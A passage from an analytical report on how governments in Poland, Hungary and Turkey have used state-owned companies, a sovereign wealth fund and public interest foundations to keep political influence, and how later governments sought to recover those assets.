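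Orlen is also preparing to claim compensation. Poland Insight's *State Treasury Reshapes Orlen Supervisory Board* reports that shareholders authorised claims against Obajtek and Michał Róg, a former management board member. At the same meeting, which the treasury had requested, they dismissed the supervisory board's chairman, his deputy and one other member.

In August 2026, prosecutors indicted three former managers of Orlen and its Swiss trading subsidiary over losses of $378 million, about 1.5 billion złoty, according to *Gigantyczna afera na 378 milionów dolarów* (Starużyk, 2026).

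These cases could give future managers a reason to refuse improper orders, but they could also become an election issue. Przemysław Czarnek, Law and Justice's candidate for prime minister, promised that those behind the October request would answer for it. Managers may conclude that they are safest obeying whichever party they expect to control the prosecutors next.

### Public money in a private bank

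Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán's and Hungary's richest man, came to control the country's second-largest bank after the state had paid for much of its foundations. Daily News Hungary's *Wealthiest Hungarian gains control of Hungary's second-largest bank built on public funds* summarises an investigation by the news site Válasz Online. MBH Bank combined three lenders:

- The Takarék Group brought together Hungary's savings cooperatives. In 2013 the government provided 136 billion forints to integrate them. The money went into government bonds and had grown to 188 billion by 2020.
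- MKB had cost the state several hundred billion forints to stabilise. A circle around Mészáros and Ádám Matolcsy, the son of the then central bank governor, later acquired it for 37 billion.
- Budapest Bank belonged to the state, which contributed it to the merger.

The government left the 188 billion forints in the new group through bonds instead of taking the money back or exchanging it for ordinary shares, so the state received interest but no significant influence. Válasz Online's analysts estimate that the terms cost the state 10 billion forints a year, or 200 billion over 20 years. The estimate assumes the group would otherwise have paid about 5 percentage points more in interest, which is plausible for risky long-term capital but hard to verify.

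In summer 2024 a 23% stake in MBH passed from a fund manager linked to Matolcsy to entities tied to Mészáros. By 2025 Mészáros's interests held nearly 70% of the bank and the state held 20%. MBH had 2.4 million customers and 400 branches.

The state then sold another 5%. Transparency International's Hungarian branch and Ákos Hadházy, a former member of parliament, went to court to obtain the contract. Népszava's *Transparency International* (2026) reports their conclusion that the shares went to Mészáros at half price, costing the state 50 billion forints. A loss of that size would mean the whole bank was worth about 2 trillion forints.

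Orbán's government gave up its formal influence over MBH, but it probably kept informal influence while Fidesz was in power. The bank's owner had good reason to cooperate because so many of the owner's other businesses depended on the government. The lack of formal influence mattered once Fidesz lost the election, because a 15% stake did not allow the new government to replace the bank's managers.

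### State assets for 4iG

The telecom company 4iG grew through several deals with the state. It gained control of Antenna Hungária, which runs Hungary's broadcast towers, while the state kept a minority stake. In January 2023 it bought a controlling 51% of Vodafone's Hungarian business, and a state company bought the other 49%.

In June 2025 the government announced that 4iG would also take over stakes from N7, the state's defence holding company, including shares in the Hungarian operations of the German arms maker Rheinmetall and of Airbus Helicopters. Bloomberg's *Orban-Backed Firm Surges on Hungary Defense Privatization Plan* (2025) reports that 4iG's share price jumped after the announcement, and describes Orbán as having groomed the company into a national champion. As with MBH, the government could expect to keep much of its influence after the sale.

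### MBH and 4iG since April 2026

Both companies' shares fell sharply after Fidesz lost, while the wider Budapest market rose. Szakacs and Kahn, in *Life after Orban*, attribute the falls to investors no longer paying extra for political connections. 4iG denied benefiting from favouritism. MBH said it complied strictly with Hungarian and EU procurement law, but that does not address how its owners acquired the bank.

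Share prices are imperfect evidence of past favours, because investors may also have feared that Magyar's government would punish the companies by cancelling contracts or seizing assets. Magyar has promised to review defence contracts, and Gyenis (2026), in *Tőkéstárs vagy tettestárs?*, described a search in June for legal grounds to act against banks owned by Orbán's allies.

MBH also lost money in the first half of 2026, but mostly for other reasons. *Veszteségbe fordult az MBH működése* (Papp, 2026) lists 80.7 billion forints in bank and windfall taxes, 45.7 billion in transaction duties and a 23.8 billion loss from a cap on interest rates. Excluding these and other adjustments, the bank made over 88 billion, slightly more than a year earlier. In Portfolio's *Mégis mi történik az MBH Banknál a választások óta?* (2026), Gergely Gózon, the bank's deputy chief executive for strategy and finance,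 put the loss at 22.5 billion. He acknowledged that customers had withdrawn substantial deposits in the second quarter, but attributed this to the stronger forint, seasonal effects and one-off payments before the election, not politics.

MBH's ownership is still changing. In September 2026, Népszava's *Matolcsy Ádám újra megjelent az MBH tulajdonosi körében* (2026) reported that a fund linked to Ádám Matolcsy had acquired 6.2% of the bank. By December, Mészáros held almost 46% indirectly and the state held about 15%, according to Portfolio's *Magyar Péter kijelentette* (2026).

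In an interview reported that month, Magyar said that the state should have a majority of MBH and that he hoped it would. Recovering public money is a reasonable aim, but a majority would also let his government and its successors choose who runs the bank, which would give them power over its lending. State banks in Turkey have used that power to finance purchases of media companies. Magyar could instead recover the money and sell the shares to investors with no ties to either party.

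### When is a national champion good for the nation?

Governments often defend such companies as national champions, large enough to compete abroad, secure essential supplies and keep important decisions at home. Kosc (2024) writes in *Orlen sold Lotos assets for at least €1.15bn below market value* that Law and Justice wanted a bigger Orlen that could compete in the global oil and gas market. Supporters of buying Pekao could add that a foreign parent bank might cut lending in Poland to deal with a crisis in its own country.

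These arguments have some basis. A small refiner has less bargaining power with oil producers, and a government may reasonably worry about who owns the country's banks or arms factories. But they are so broad that a party could use them to defend almost any purchase. To judge whether a company served the country or the party, it helps to know what benefits the government calculated beforehand, whether rival buyers could compete for state assets, and who received the voting rights and profits in return for public money.

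Orlen does poorly on preparation, since it agreed to pursue the Lotos merger before estimating the benefits. The argument about foreign ownership is also weak in Orlen's case, because the merger brought Aramco into a Polish refinery and gave MOL hundreds of stations. But the treasury received shares in the enlarged Orlen, so the public kept a large part of whatever the merger gained. Tusk's coalition has kept the company together, perhaps because it sees industrial value in Orlen, or perhaps because no government wants to give up so much influence.

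MBH is harder to defend. A larger bank may have lower costs and compete better with foreign-owned rivals, which is a reason to merge the three lenders. But it doesn't justify letting Mészáros's circle own most of the merged bank while the state put in 188 billion forints of public money and got almost no say. The government could have created the same large bank and taken ordinary shares for its money.

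The decisive evidence on 4iG's telecom and defence deals would be whether other companies could bid, what independent valuers thought the assets were worth and what the state received. 4iG's closeness to Orbán would matter much less if it paid a fair price after open competition. If the state chose 4iG in advance and sold cheaply, the size of the resulting company would not justify the sale.

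## Turkey's wealth fund under the president

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan chairs the board of the Turkey Wealth Fund and appoints its members. The fund is the main shareholder in many of the state's largest companies. In Poland, by contrast, a government that wants new managers at a state company has to win a vote at a shareholders' meeting.

Most sovereign wealth funds invest a surplus, typically from oil. Turkey had no surplus, so its fund started with companies the state already owned and raised money by borrowing. Al-Monitor described it in 2020 as a kind of "parallel budget" that operated with little accountability.

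### What the law allows

Parliament created the fund, officially called Türkiye Wealth Fund, in August 2016, a month after a failed coup. According to the English text of Law No. 6741 published by the fund, its purposes are to deepen the capital markets, bring public assets into the economy, raise money from outside and join large strategic investments. A management company attached to the presidency runs the fund under private law.

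Without a vote in parliament, the president can transfer to the fund any shares the treasury owns and any surplus money or property of a public body. The fund can borrow in Turkey and abroad without the approvals that other laws would require, and it can pledge its assets as security.

Under the original law, the prime minister appointed the fund's board, which has at least five members. When Turkey abolished that office in 2018, a decree gave the president most of the prime minister's and cabinet's powers over the fund, including approval of its three-year investment plan. The law now refers only to "related legislation" for board appointments, which Erdoğan makes by decree in practice.

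The fund pays no income or corporate tax. It is also exempt from the laws on public procurement, civil service staffing, privatization and competition, and from the law under which the Court of Accounts, Turkey's state auditor, examines public bodies. Companies in which the fund buys a majority have most of the same exemptions, but competition law still applies to them. On a plain reading, companies that the fund received for free do not get these exemptions. This would explain why the Court of Accounts could still report on Ziraat Bank's overdue media loan years after Ziraat joined the fund.

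Three groups review the fund's accounts:

1. An independent audit firm checks the financial statements.
2. At least three auditors appointed by the president examine the audited statements and the fund's activities, and report to him by the end of November.
3. The presidency sends both sets of reports to parliament by the end of December, and the Planning and Budget Commission discusses them by the end of January.

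The second stage is weak because the president's own auditors examine a board that he chairs. The third stage comes late. Türkiye Wealth Fund's *Newsletter January–June 2026* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed the 2024 accounts in January 2026, more than a year after the end of that year. The president's auditors originally had to report by the end of June, but parliament has extended the deadline twice.

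### The Constitutional Court objects

The Constitutional Court upheld the fund's exemption from Court of Accounts audits in January 2018. It reasoned that the constitution requires parliament to oversee companies owned mostly by the state but lets parliament decide how, and that the three-stage audit was enough.

In 2022 parliament extended the exemptions to companies that the fund bought and to their subsidiaries. More than 130 members of parliament challenged the change, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in June 2025 (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2025). The court held that parliament had exempted a whole category of companies from the rules for public enterprises without setting out a framework to replace them. It also found that the three-stage audit did not cover the purchased companies, so parliament had no way to oversee them. Three judges dissented on the first point and two on the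 second.

The judgment appeared in the official gazette on 5 December 2025. Seven weeks later, parliament passed a new law that restored the exemptions. Parliament responded to the court's first objection by stating that ordinary company law applies to the purchased companies, and met the second by extending the three-stage audit to them. The judgment therefore led to some oversight of these companies, but the president's auditors carry out much of it.

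### From treasury shares to a presidential company

In 2017 the government transferred the treasury's shares in Ziraat Bank, the pipeline company BOTAŞ and several other firms to the fund. Mondaq's *Turkish Treasury's Shares in Public Companies Transferred to Sovereign Wealth Fund* reports that the fund also received 3 billion lira from a defence industry fund for three months. That year's transfers also included Halkbank, Turkish Airlines and the Istanbul stock exchange. Altan, Başgöz and Gülüm (2017) pointed out in a March client note, *Turkish Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund could use these assets as collateral to finance large infrastructure projects.

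The fund did little with its companies at first. Officials disagreed about what the fund was for, according to Fortune's *Turkey’s Autocratic President Has Named a New Chair* (2018). Some wanted to run the companies for profit, some wanted to use the assets to calm financial markets, and others wanted to borrow against them. Erdoğan publicly said he was disappointed, and the fund's first chief executive lost his job.

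On 12 September 2018 Erdoğan appointed himself chairman of the wealth fund and replaced its entire management. Central Banking's *Erdoğan takes control of Turkey’s SWF* reports that he made his son-in-law, the finance minister Berat Albayrak, his deputy. The chief executive of Ziraat, a state bank owned by the fund, also joined the board.

The new general manager, Zafer Sönmez, had worked for Malaysia's state investment company and was a reasonable choice for a fund that had lacked direction. Erdoğan's appointments combined professional experience with family and political loyalty.

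### Turkcell and Türk Telekom

In June 2020 the fund announced that it would take control of Turkcell, Turkey's biggest mobile operator, in what was then its largest acquisition. Turkcell's *Shareholder Structure* lists a subsidiary of the fund as holding 26.2% of the shares. The investment company IMTIS Holdings has 19.8%, and the other 54% are publicly traded.

The fund can name most of Turkcell's directors with a 26.2% stake because 15% of the company's capital consists of Group A shares, which carry privileges in nominating and electing directors. Turkcell confirms in its governance filing that its shares have unequal voting rights and refers to the articles of association for the details. With ordinary voting, the fund would have a majority only if less than 52.4% of the capital were represented at a meeting. The Polish treasury has a slightly larger stake in PKO Bank Polski but still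 needs some support from other investors to win a vote.

In 2022 the fund acquired a majority of Türk Telekom, which the state had privatized in 2005. Türk Telekom's *Ownership Structure* lists the fund's stake as 60% and the treasury's as 25%. The fund holds another 1.68% in publicly traded shares, so the state owns almost 87%. The fund now controls two competing telecom operators. Competition law applies to Türk Telekom but not to the fund.

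Several people on Türk Telekom's board come from the government or the ruling party. Türk Telekom's *Board of Directors* gives these biographies:

- The chairman, İsmail İlhan Hatipoğlu, is a deputy minister of treasury and finance.
- Ebubekir Şahin, the chief executive and vice chairman, was elected chairman of the broadcasting regulator in 2019 and took over the company in October 2025.
- Mehmet Reşat Bahçeevli led Erdoğan's 1994 campaign for mayor of Istanbul.
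- Enver İskurt, an "independent" member, has been a deputy transport minister since 2018.
- Betül Altınsoy, another "independent" member, was a deputy secretary general of the ruling AKP from 2023 to 2025.

Some of them have relevant experience. İskurt is a civil engineer with a long career in highways, and Altınsoy is a commercial lawyer. But a serving deputy minister is not independent enough of the government to reassure a private shareholder. In Poland, Orlen's articles at least bar employees of political parties from the management board.

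### Assets and debts

In 2025 the fund held 34 companies in seven sectors, as well as two licences and 46 properties. Its general manager, Arda Ermut, told parliament's budget commission that total assets had risen from 9.4 trillion lira at the end of 2023 to 12.7 trillion, or roughly $360 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye Wealth Fund's investments since inception reach $18 billion*. Most of this is owed to others, including customers with deposits at the fund's large banks. Daily Sabah puts the fund's equity at 2 trillion lira at the end of 2024.

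Foreign investors have become more willing to lend to the fund. In 2019 it borrowed €1 billion from foreign lenders with a treasury guarantee. In September 2025 it sold $1 billion of bonds to investors outside the United States, who had offered to buy nearly ten times as much, according to Türkiye Wealth Fund's *TVF E-Bülten Temmuz–Aralık 2025* (2025). It has also raised more than $1.8 billion through Islamic finance, some of it without collateral or a guarantee. These amounts do not represent the fund's total debt.

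Türkiye Wealth Fund has put some of its money into companies the state already controlled. Its *Annual Report 2020* lists capital injections into public banks among that year's activities, alongside the Turkcell purchase.

Ermut was still running the fund in the first half of 2026. In May the fund sold 5% of the insurer Türkiye Sigorta to foreign institutions for about 6.75 billion lira. The fund had owned 81.1%, so it kept control, which made the sale a reluctant privatization like those in Poland.

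### State bank lending before local elections

The best evidence that Turkish governments used state companies to win votes comes from bank loans. Bircan and Saka (2021), in *Lending Cycles and Real Outcomes*, compared lending by state and private banks in the same provinces around local elections. Their data cover all bank loans in Turkey, by quarter and province, from the end of 2007, so the lending results rest on two local elections, in March 2009 and March 2014.

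The state banks were Ziraat, Halkbank and Vakıfbank, which typically held about a third of the banking sector's assets. After the financial crisis of 1999–2001, the government agreed with the International Monetary Fund to give Ziraat and Halkbank a politically independent board and prepare them for privatization. The government later sold some shares in Halkbank and Vakıfbank but kept control of all three banks.

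Local elections suit this kind of study because their five-year schedule is fixed, so a government cannot call one early when the economy is doing well. Private banks show how lending would probably have changed without political pressure. Bircan and Saka divided provinces by whether the mayor belonged to the AKP and whether the race was close, meaning that its margin was smaller than the median of about 14 percentage points.

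The table shows how state banks' lending changed compared with private banks' in the four quarters up to and including an election. It covers metropolitan provinces, where the estimates are most reliable.

| Mayor's party | Safe provinces | Effect of a close race | Contested provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKP | −14.7% | +13.2% | about −1% |
| Opposition | −6.1% | −8.9% | about −15% |

The 13.2% and 8.9% figures are easy to misread. The first measures the difference in lending from safe AKP provinces, where state banks were cutting back, although Bircan and Saka describe it as an increase. In contested provinces with an AKP mayor, state banks lent about as much as they would have without an election. Where the opposition held a contested province, they cut lending by about 15% compared with private banks. On these estimates, state banks helped the government's vulnerable mayors mainly by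 sparing them a general cut, rather than by giving them extra money.

Private banks filled only part of the gap. Total lending in contested opposition provinces fell by 5.9% compared with periods without an election, while the change in contested AKP provinces was too small to distinguish from zero. Consumer loans did not follow this pattern, which suggests that the aim was to influence voters through their employers.

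Before elections, the lending cuts in contested opposition provinces reduced assets, jobs and sales in industries that relied heavily on state banks. Bircan and Saka estimate that the electoral cycle left productivity 1.9% below its efficient level, because credit fell most where businesses would have used it best. They put the total loss from misallocated labour and capital at about 25%, so election lending accounted for a small part of it.

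The study cannshow who told the banks to do this, or whether they acted without being told. Bircan and Saka acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out differences in businesses' demand for loans. They tested for this in several ways. In one test, they assigned false election dates, and the pattern disappeared. An earlier study that they cite found no political lending around Turkish parliamentary elections. They suggest that the results differ because the AKP faced little competition nationally at the time but could easily lose a particular city.

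Both elections took place before the wealth fund existed, so the fund cannot have caused this pattern; ordinary state ownership of the banks was enough to produce it. The fund has since put Ziraat and Halkbank under a board led by the president, whose party still contests local elections. We would need new data from the 2019 and 2024 elections to establish whether this has made political lending worse.

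### TMSF is a trustee, not a shareholder

Turkey has another powerful state fund, the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund, known by its Turkish initials, TMSF. It began in 1983 as an insurer of bank deposits and later took over failed banks. Since 2016 it has also run private companies that courts have removed from their owners' control during criminal investigations.

A judge can appoint a trustee if there is strong reason to suspect that someone is using a company to commit a crime. TMSF, the state deposit insurance fund, then chooses the company's managers. The owners keep their shares but lose control while the case continues. According to Turkey's Constitutional Court, the law on companies seized after the coup attempt also lets TMSF sell a company before a verdict because of its finances or market conditions, and hold the proceeds until the trial ends.

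| | Turkey Wealth Fund | TMSF |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Shareholder | Court-appointed trustee |
| How it gains control | Transfers from the state, purchases | Court orders in criminal cases |
| Companies | 34 in 2025 | 949 at the end of 2025 |
| Their total assets | 12.7 trillion lira | 880 billion lira |
| Court of Accounts audit | Exempt | Yes |

The TMSF figures come from SDIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) (SDIF is TMSF's English abbreviation), and the asset total is for 30 September 2025. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s state fund becomes country’s largest corporate power* gave a higher count of 1,123 companies in December 2025, but a lower asset total of 361.2 billion lira. The higher count may include firms in liquidation or firms in which TMSF manages only some of the shares, and the asset figure is probably older.

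A year earlier, TMSF had 699 companies with assets of 218 billion lira, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s state trustee fund nears $20 billion in assets*. The assets quadrupled in that year, which inflation cannot explain. TMSF's earlier mandate to act as trustee had expired in July 2024, and a law of February 2025 gave it a new five-year mandate covering suspected crimes including money laundering and terrorist financing.

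TMSF and the wealth fund have different legal roles, but companies can pass from one to the other. Courts have issued final confiscation orders for 204 of the companies that TMSF managed. Twelve of these belonged to the Koza group and went to the president's wealth fund. Koza was one of the conglomerates that the authorities took over in their crackdown on the Gülen movement, the religious group that Erdoğan blames for the coup attempt.

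### Which has done more against critics?

TMSF has done far more than the wealth fund, which mostly received companies that already belonged to the state or bought shares from their owners. TMSF takes control of private companies against their owners' will. It has also been selling the assets of the 151 media outlets that emergency decrees closed after the coup attempt, including 34 television stations and 73 newspapers, magazines and printing houses. In autumn 2025 it held auctions for two more television channels, Flash TV Haber and Ekotürk. That December, courts put it in charge of the digital broadcaster GAİN in an investigation into alleged money laundering and illegal betting.

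The recent expansion accelerated after authorities arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's mayor and a leading opposition figure, in March 2025. Berk Esen, a political scientist at Sabancı University, argues that the AKP has used TMSF to redirect resources and sideline business groups it sees as rivals. Other analysts think the government wants to show voters that it pursues corruption everywhere, not only in the opposition.

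The authorities say that trusteeship protects a company's assets and jobs and stops criminals from using the company to launder money or finance terrorism. This is a legitimate aim, and a suspect who keeps control of a company can empty it before trial. The courts have revoked 731 trusteeships in full, which is only partly reassuring, because hundreds of owners had lost control of their businesses before the courts returned it. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, founded by exiled Turkish journalists, reports that critics object to the state taking control of companies before any final conviction and without effective remedies.

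The wealth fund justifies itself mainly on economic grounds. According to Türkiye Wealth Fund, Ermut told journalists that many states gather public assets under one roof to achieve "synergy, efficiency, and effectiveness". In Türkiye Wealth Fund's *2023 Integrated Annual Report*, Erdoğan calls the fund the public's entrepreneur and investor. A single owner may well borrow more cheaply and coordinate companies better than several ministries. But neither benefit depends on having the president as chairman or excluding the state auditor.

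The president can still use the wealth fund against critics in less visible ways. Its banks decide who gets credit, and after Ziraat joined the fund, it lent most of the purchase price of the Doğan media group. Selling all of the fund's shares would make such loans harder to arrange, but it would not stop a court from handing a broadcaster to TMSF.

### A fund that no rival has inherited

The AKP has governed throughout the fund's existence, so nobody knows how another party would use it. The law gives power over the fund to whoever is president. A successor could replace the whole management by decree, as Erdoğan did in a single day in 2018, and would then control the fund's votes in Ziraat, Turkcell and Türk Telekom without persuading any other shareholder in the fund. They could also appoint the fund's auditors and transfer more state companies to it.

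Parliament would have to pass a law to restore the Court of Accounts' oversight or end the exemptions. A president without a parliamentary majority would inherit nearly all of Erdoğan's powers over the fund and be unable to repeal them, while a president with a majority would have to decide whether to give them up.

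## Hungary's transfer of state shares to foundations and their recovery

The Hungarian state owned about a quarter of the oil company MOL until 2020, but Viktor Orbán's government left its successor almost no shares in it. The government gave the shares to foundations run by trustees it chose, and Fidesz's majority in parliament passed a law letting those trustees choose their own successors. The government also transferred shares in Gedeon Richter, a drug maker, to such foundations. In Turkey, by contrast, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's successor would inherit the Turkey Wealth Fund's shares.

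A government that keeps its shares passes them on to whoever wins the next election, which is how Donald Tusk's ministers came to control Orlen. It can avoid this by selling to a friendly businessman, but he may change sides once another party hands out the public contracts. A foundation is safer for a party that fears defeat. It has no owner, so nobody can buy it or outvote its trustees, and if dividends cover its expenses, it does not need money from the next government. As long as the trustees appoint their own replacements and the law protecting them is hard to repeal, a defeated party's supporters can keep voting the state's former shares and spending the income.

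The Hungarian legal form is the public interest foundation, or KEKVA.

### From a quarter of MOL to eight votes

On 5 June 2019 the Hungarian state placed 81,942,946 MOL shares, 10% of the company, in the trust management of the foundation that runs Corvinus University of Budapest. The foundation administered the shares while the state still owned them, then became their owner on 18 August 2020, according to MOL's *Notifications on change in voting rights* (2020). The law behind this gift also supported Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college and think tank close to Fidesz, which received another 10% of MOL that year.

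The state still held 5.24% of MOL. On 28 July 2021 it gave all of this except its single "B" share, which carried eight votes, to the new MOL New Europe Foundation. MOL and a subsidiary gave the same number of shares, bringing the foundation's total to 10.49%, according to MOL's *Notifications on change in voting rights* (2021).

| Date | What happened | State's votes in MOL | Share of all votes |
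|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Before the gifts | about 206.9 million | 25.24% |
| 2020 | MCC receives 10% | 124,920,950 | 15.24% |
| 18 August 2020 | Corvinus foundation receives 10% | 42,978,004 | 5.24% |
| 28 July 2021 | New Europe Foundation receives 5.24% | 8 | 0.000001% |
| September 2026 | Tisza's government recovers two of the three blocks | 124,920,950 | 15.24% |

The first row adds MCC's 10% back to the number that MOL reported for August 2020. All the figures ignore MOL's voting cap.

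The Budapest Business Journal reported that the law that transferred the MOL shares also gave the Corvinus foundation 18,637,486 shares in Richter, which cut the state's stake in the company from 15.25% to 5.25%. MCC also held 10% of Richter.

MOL caps each shareholder's votes at 10%, so the state's shares could carry many more votes once they were divided among three foundations. MCC, the Corvinus foundation and the New Europe Foundation could each cast about 10%, or 30% together, provided MOL treated them as independent of one another. MOL's contribution of its own shares also added votes, because shares that a company holds in itself normally carry none until it gives them to someone else.

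The three foundations could count as independent only if they did not openly coordinate their votes. The filings show how many votes each foundation had, but not how it used them. Still, after giving away all its ordinary shares, the government may well have had more votes on its side at MOL than it could cast as an owner.

### Trustees who choose their successors

Hungary's *Act IX of 2021 on public interest asset management foundations* set the rules for these bodies. Each foundation has a managing board of no more than five trustees and a supervisory board of at least three people. The government, as founder, chose the first trustees. It could also give the trustees its own powers over the foundation, which the Act calls founder's rights, but it could not then take them back.

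When a seat on either board becomes vacant, the two boards fill it jointly, and a majority of the board with the vacancy must agree. Dismissals work the same way. If the boards cannot agree on a new member within 90 days, a court decides, on a proposal from the foundation's asset auditor, an outside monitor. The founder appoints the first auditor, and the two boards may choose later ones with a court's approval. A later government has no say in any of these steps unless the foundation's deed gives it one.

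Fidesz then made the rules hard to change. The Act is a cardinal law, which parliament can amend only with a two-thirds majority, and the constitution requires that majority for rules on public interest foundations. The drafters also anticipated that a government might leave the Act in place and legislate around it, so a later law on how the foundations operate binds them only if it too passed with a two-thirds majority. Parliament needs the same majority to change a foundation's public duty, such as running a particular university. Even then, the assets that served the duty can go back to the donor only in return for payment.

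The foundations' legal protections also covered their funding. A foundation that performs a public duty is entitled to at least as much state aid as a comparable state institution, and the state must sign framework agreements of 15 to 25 years with foundations that it finances by contract. A new government therefore could not legally withhold this funding to force a university foundation to cooperate.

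The state could recover the shares in two ways. It had an option to buy donated shares in listed companies, on conditions set out in each foundation's deed. Also, if a foundation ceased to exist without a successor, its company shares returned to whoever had donated them, a rule that became important in 2026.

### A dividend two days before the election

On 10 April 2026, two days before Hungarians voted, MOL's shareholders approved dividends of about 241 billion forints. DeSmog's *Orbán Allies Awarded £57 Million from Hungary State Oil Giant* put MCC's dividend at around 24 billion. At 300 forints a share, the Corvinus foundation could expect the same amount and the New Europe Foundation nearly 26 billion. Together the three foundations were due about 75 billion forints, or roughly €200 million, from one year's profits. The state would have been due 62 billion if it had kept its 25% stake.

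MCC had already put its wealth to political use. DeSmog reports that MCC promoted Orbán's ideas at events with politicians from across Europe and America, and that it hosted the US vice-president, JD Vance, that April while he was campaigning for Orbán's re-election. Kenneth Haar of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns for lobbying transparency, warned that MCC was filling its reserves to fight the next government.

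Hungarian media questioned the date of the meeting, because MOL usually declares dividends in late April and had met after the elections in 2014 and 2018. The company replied that the law requires a meeting in April and that it pays all shareholders on equal terms. The date probably mattered less than the critics thought, since Magyar's ministers did not take office until 12 May and a meeting in late April would also have fallen under Orbán's outgoing government.

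The date of payment mattered more, and Magyar reportedly asked for MCC's dividend to be paid later in the year so that he could take the shares first. He raised it with MOL's chairman and chief executive, Zsolt Hernádi, on 16 April, four days after the election. According to European Interest's *Hungary's Magyar talks to MOL leadership about fuel supplies*, he was told that MOL would follow the relevant law. At that point Magyar held no office and the state had eight votes. But in July MOL announced that it would pay no dividends until it had settled with the state over the New Europe Foundation. If the finance ministry was the registered owner of MCC's shares when MOL paid, the budget received about 24.6 billion forints that MCC had expected.

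### Fidesz's case for the foundations

The preamble to the 2021 Act justifies the model by the foundations' "independence as private law actors from the government" and their need for long-term legal stability. This is a serious argument, because a university with a large endowment can plan for decades without having to please the ministers who write an annual budget. An endowment is of little use if each new government can take it back, so there is also a reason to require more than a simple majority to do so. The argument is strongest for the Corvinus foundation, whose dividends support an established university.

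The Act did much less to protect the foundations from the party that created them. Trustees could hold any other office, including a political one. A university's senate could choose one member of the supervisory board but no trustees, and an existing foundation did not have to give it that seat until one fell vacant. If Fidesz had wanted foundations independent of every government, it could have let universities, professional bodies and the opposition name some of the trustees. Tisza's media law later did something like this for public broadcasting. Fidesz added a conflict-of-interest rule in 2022, in a law on the control of EU money, but the rule relied on trustees to report their own conflicts and on the boards to judge them.

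The New Europe Foundation is harder to defend as an endowment. Its five trustees included the historian Mária Schmidt, an Orbán ally, and Szilárd Demeter, who ran a state-funded cultural agency until June 2026. *Megszűnik a Mol* (Székely, 2026) lists some findings from the news site 444's 2024 investigation of the foundation. The foundation had given 11 billion forints to football academies outside Hungary, prepared to spend 27 billion on paintings by Mihály Munkácsy, and helped to pay for MCC's festival. It disputed the reporting and filed a complaint against the site. In June 2026 the authorities opened an investigation into suspected budget fraud at the foundation.

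Some of these projects may have been worthwhile. But a state that owns MOL shares can spend the dividends on football or paintings through its budget, where parliament votes on the amounts and the next parliament can end the spending.

### How Tisza took the shares back

Tisza had enough seats to change both the cardinal law and the constitution, and it used them within weeks of taking office. CMS's *Hungary strengthens transparency and anti-corruption in bid for EU funds* (2026) summarises the Sixteenth Amendment to the constitution and the accompanying Act XVIII, which appeared in the official gazette on 26 June. The measures dissolve the public interest foundations and give back to the state and to private donors what each had given.

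Foundations that do not run universities had to close by 31 August 2026. University foundations have until 1 August 2027, and parliament still has to pass further legislation on what will replace them. In the meantime, the government has regained full founder's rights over them. After an open competition and a check by the State Audit Office, new board members will serve four-year terms, renewable once.

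The audit office estimated that at least 3,000 billion forints of public wealth, or about €8 billion, had gone to the foundations (Molnár, 2026). More than 1,000 billion returned to direct state control within a few days around the August deadline, according to Portfolio.hu's *Újra jelentős tulajdonos lett a magyar állam a Molban* (2026). The university foundations presumably still hold much of the rest.

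The New Europe Foundation needed a separate settlement because MOL had supplied half of its shares. Parliament had let MOL decide whether to continue the foundation in another form, and the company's board declined in July, as Gondola's *A Mol nem működteti tovább a Mol Új Európa Alapítványt* (2026) reports. Under the agreement of 28 August, MOL got back its 43 million shares, along with about 40 billion forints in cash and bonds and 300 million forints in other property. The state took over the foundation's public duties. MOL promised to spend at least 10 billion forints over three years on causes such as sport, education and children's medicine.

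These terms look generous to MOL. The state had provided half of the foundation's shares, which earned half its dividends, yet MOL received all the cash and bonds. The state may have accepted this to get the shares quickly, or MOL may have contributed other money that the announcement did not mention.

On 2 September MOL announced that the state's votes had risen from 8 to 124,920,950, the same number it had on the morning of 18 August 2020. The state's new holding included 10% of the company from MCC, while the Corvinus foundation still had its own 10%. mfor.hu's *Jelentős befolyást szerzett a magyar állam a Molban* (2026) explains that the Corvinus foundation survives for now because it finances a university. On 4 September Richter announced that the state had taken over all of MCC's shares and now owned 10% of the company, according to Portfolio.hu's *Ismét tulajdonos lett a magyar állam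 a Richterben* (2026). The state had evidently given up its last 5.25% of Richter at some point after 2020, and it did not recover those shares along with MCC's.

No court stopped the transfers. The foundations had few legal means of challenging them, because Hungary's Constitutional Court can review a constitutional amendment only for procedural errors, and a government with founder's rights could replace trustees who wanted to sue.

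The recovery would also make the state a media owner. Molnár describes a draft decree of August 2026 that would assign MCC's MOL and Richter shares, along with two MCC companies, to the finance minister, András Kármán. One of the companies had owned the group that publishes *Mandiner*, a conservative weekly, and the English-language *European Conservative*. Magyar's government, which had just promised to end party control of public media, was about to acquire a publisher whose titles had supported its opponents. It would have to sell, close or run them, and Orlen's unfinished sale of Polska Press suggests that a sale can take years.

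### Would a simple majority have been enough?

It is tempting to conclude that the two-thirds lock failed, since it lasted only about two months after Magyar became prime minister. But it failed against a parliament that could rewrite the constitution, and no law can bind a majority of that size. A fairer test is a Tisza victory with, say, 55% of the seats. Under the 2021 Act, such a government could have done the following:

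| Aim | Would a simple majority have been enough? |
|---|---|
| Dissolve a foundation or change its public duty | No |
| Dismiss trustees or take back founder's rights | No, unless the deed allowed it |
| Fund a university foundation less well than a state university | No |
| Buy back the MOL and Richter shares | Perhaps, on the deed's conditions |
| Tax MOL's profits more heavily | Yes, but all shareholders would pay |
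| Investigate how trustees spent public money | Yes |

The option to buy was probably of little use, although it looks like the most promising route. It lapsed if the state did not act within 90 days of a call to use it, which suggests that the drafters had in mind a foundation that wanted to sell its shares. A foundation that wanted to keep them might never have triggered the option. The state would presumably also have had to pay for shares it had given away. MCC's block was worth about 360 billion forints (€1 billion) at MOL's closing price on 22 July 2026.

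Prosecutors could have pursued individual trustees, and convictions might have removed some of them, but the remaining trustees and the supervisory board would have chosen the replacements. A government with a simple majority could have put pressure on the foundations and bargained with them, perhaps with help from EU institutions that disliked the arrangement, but it could not have forced them to return any shares.

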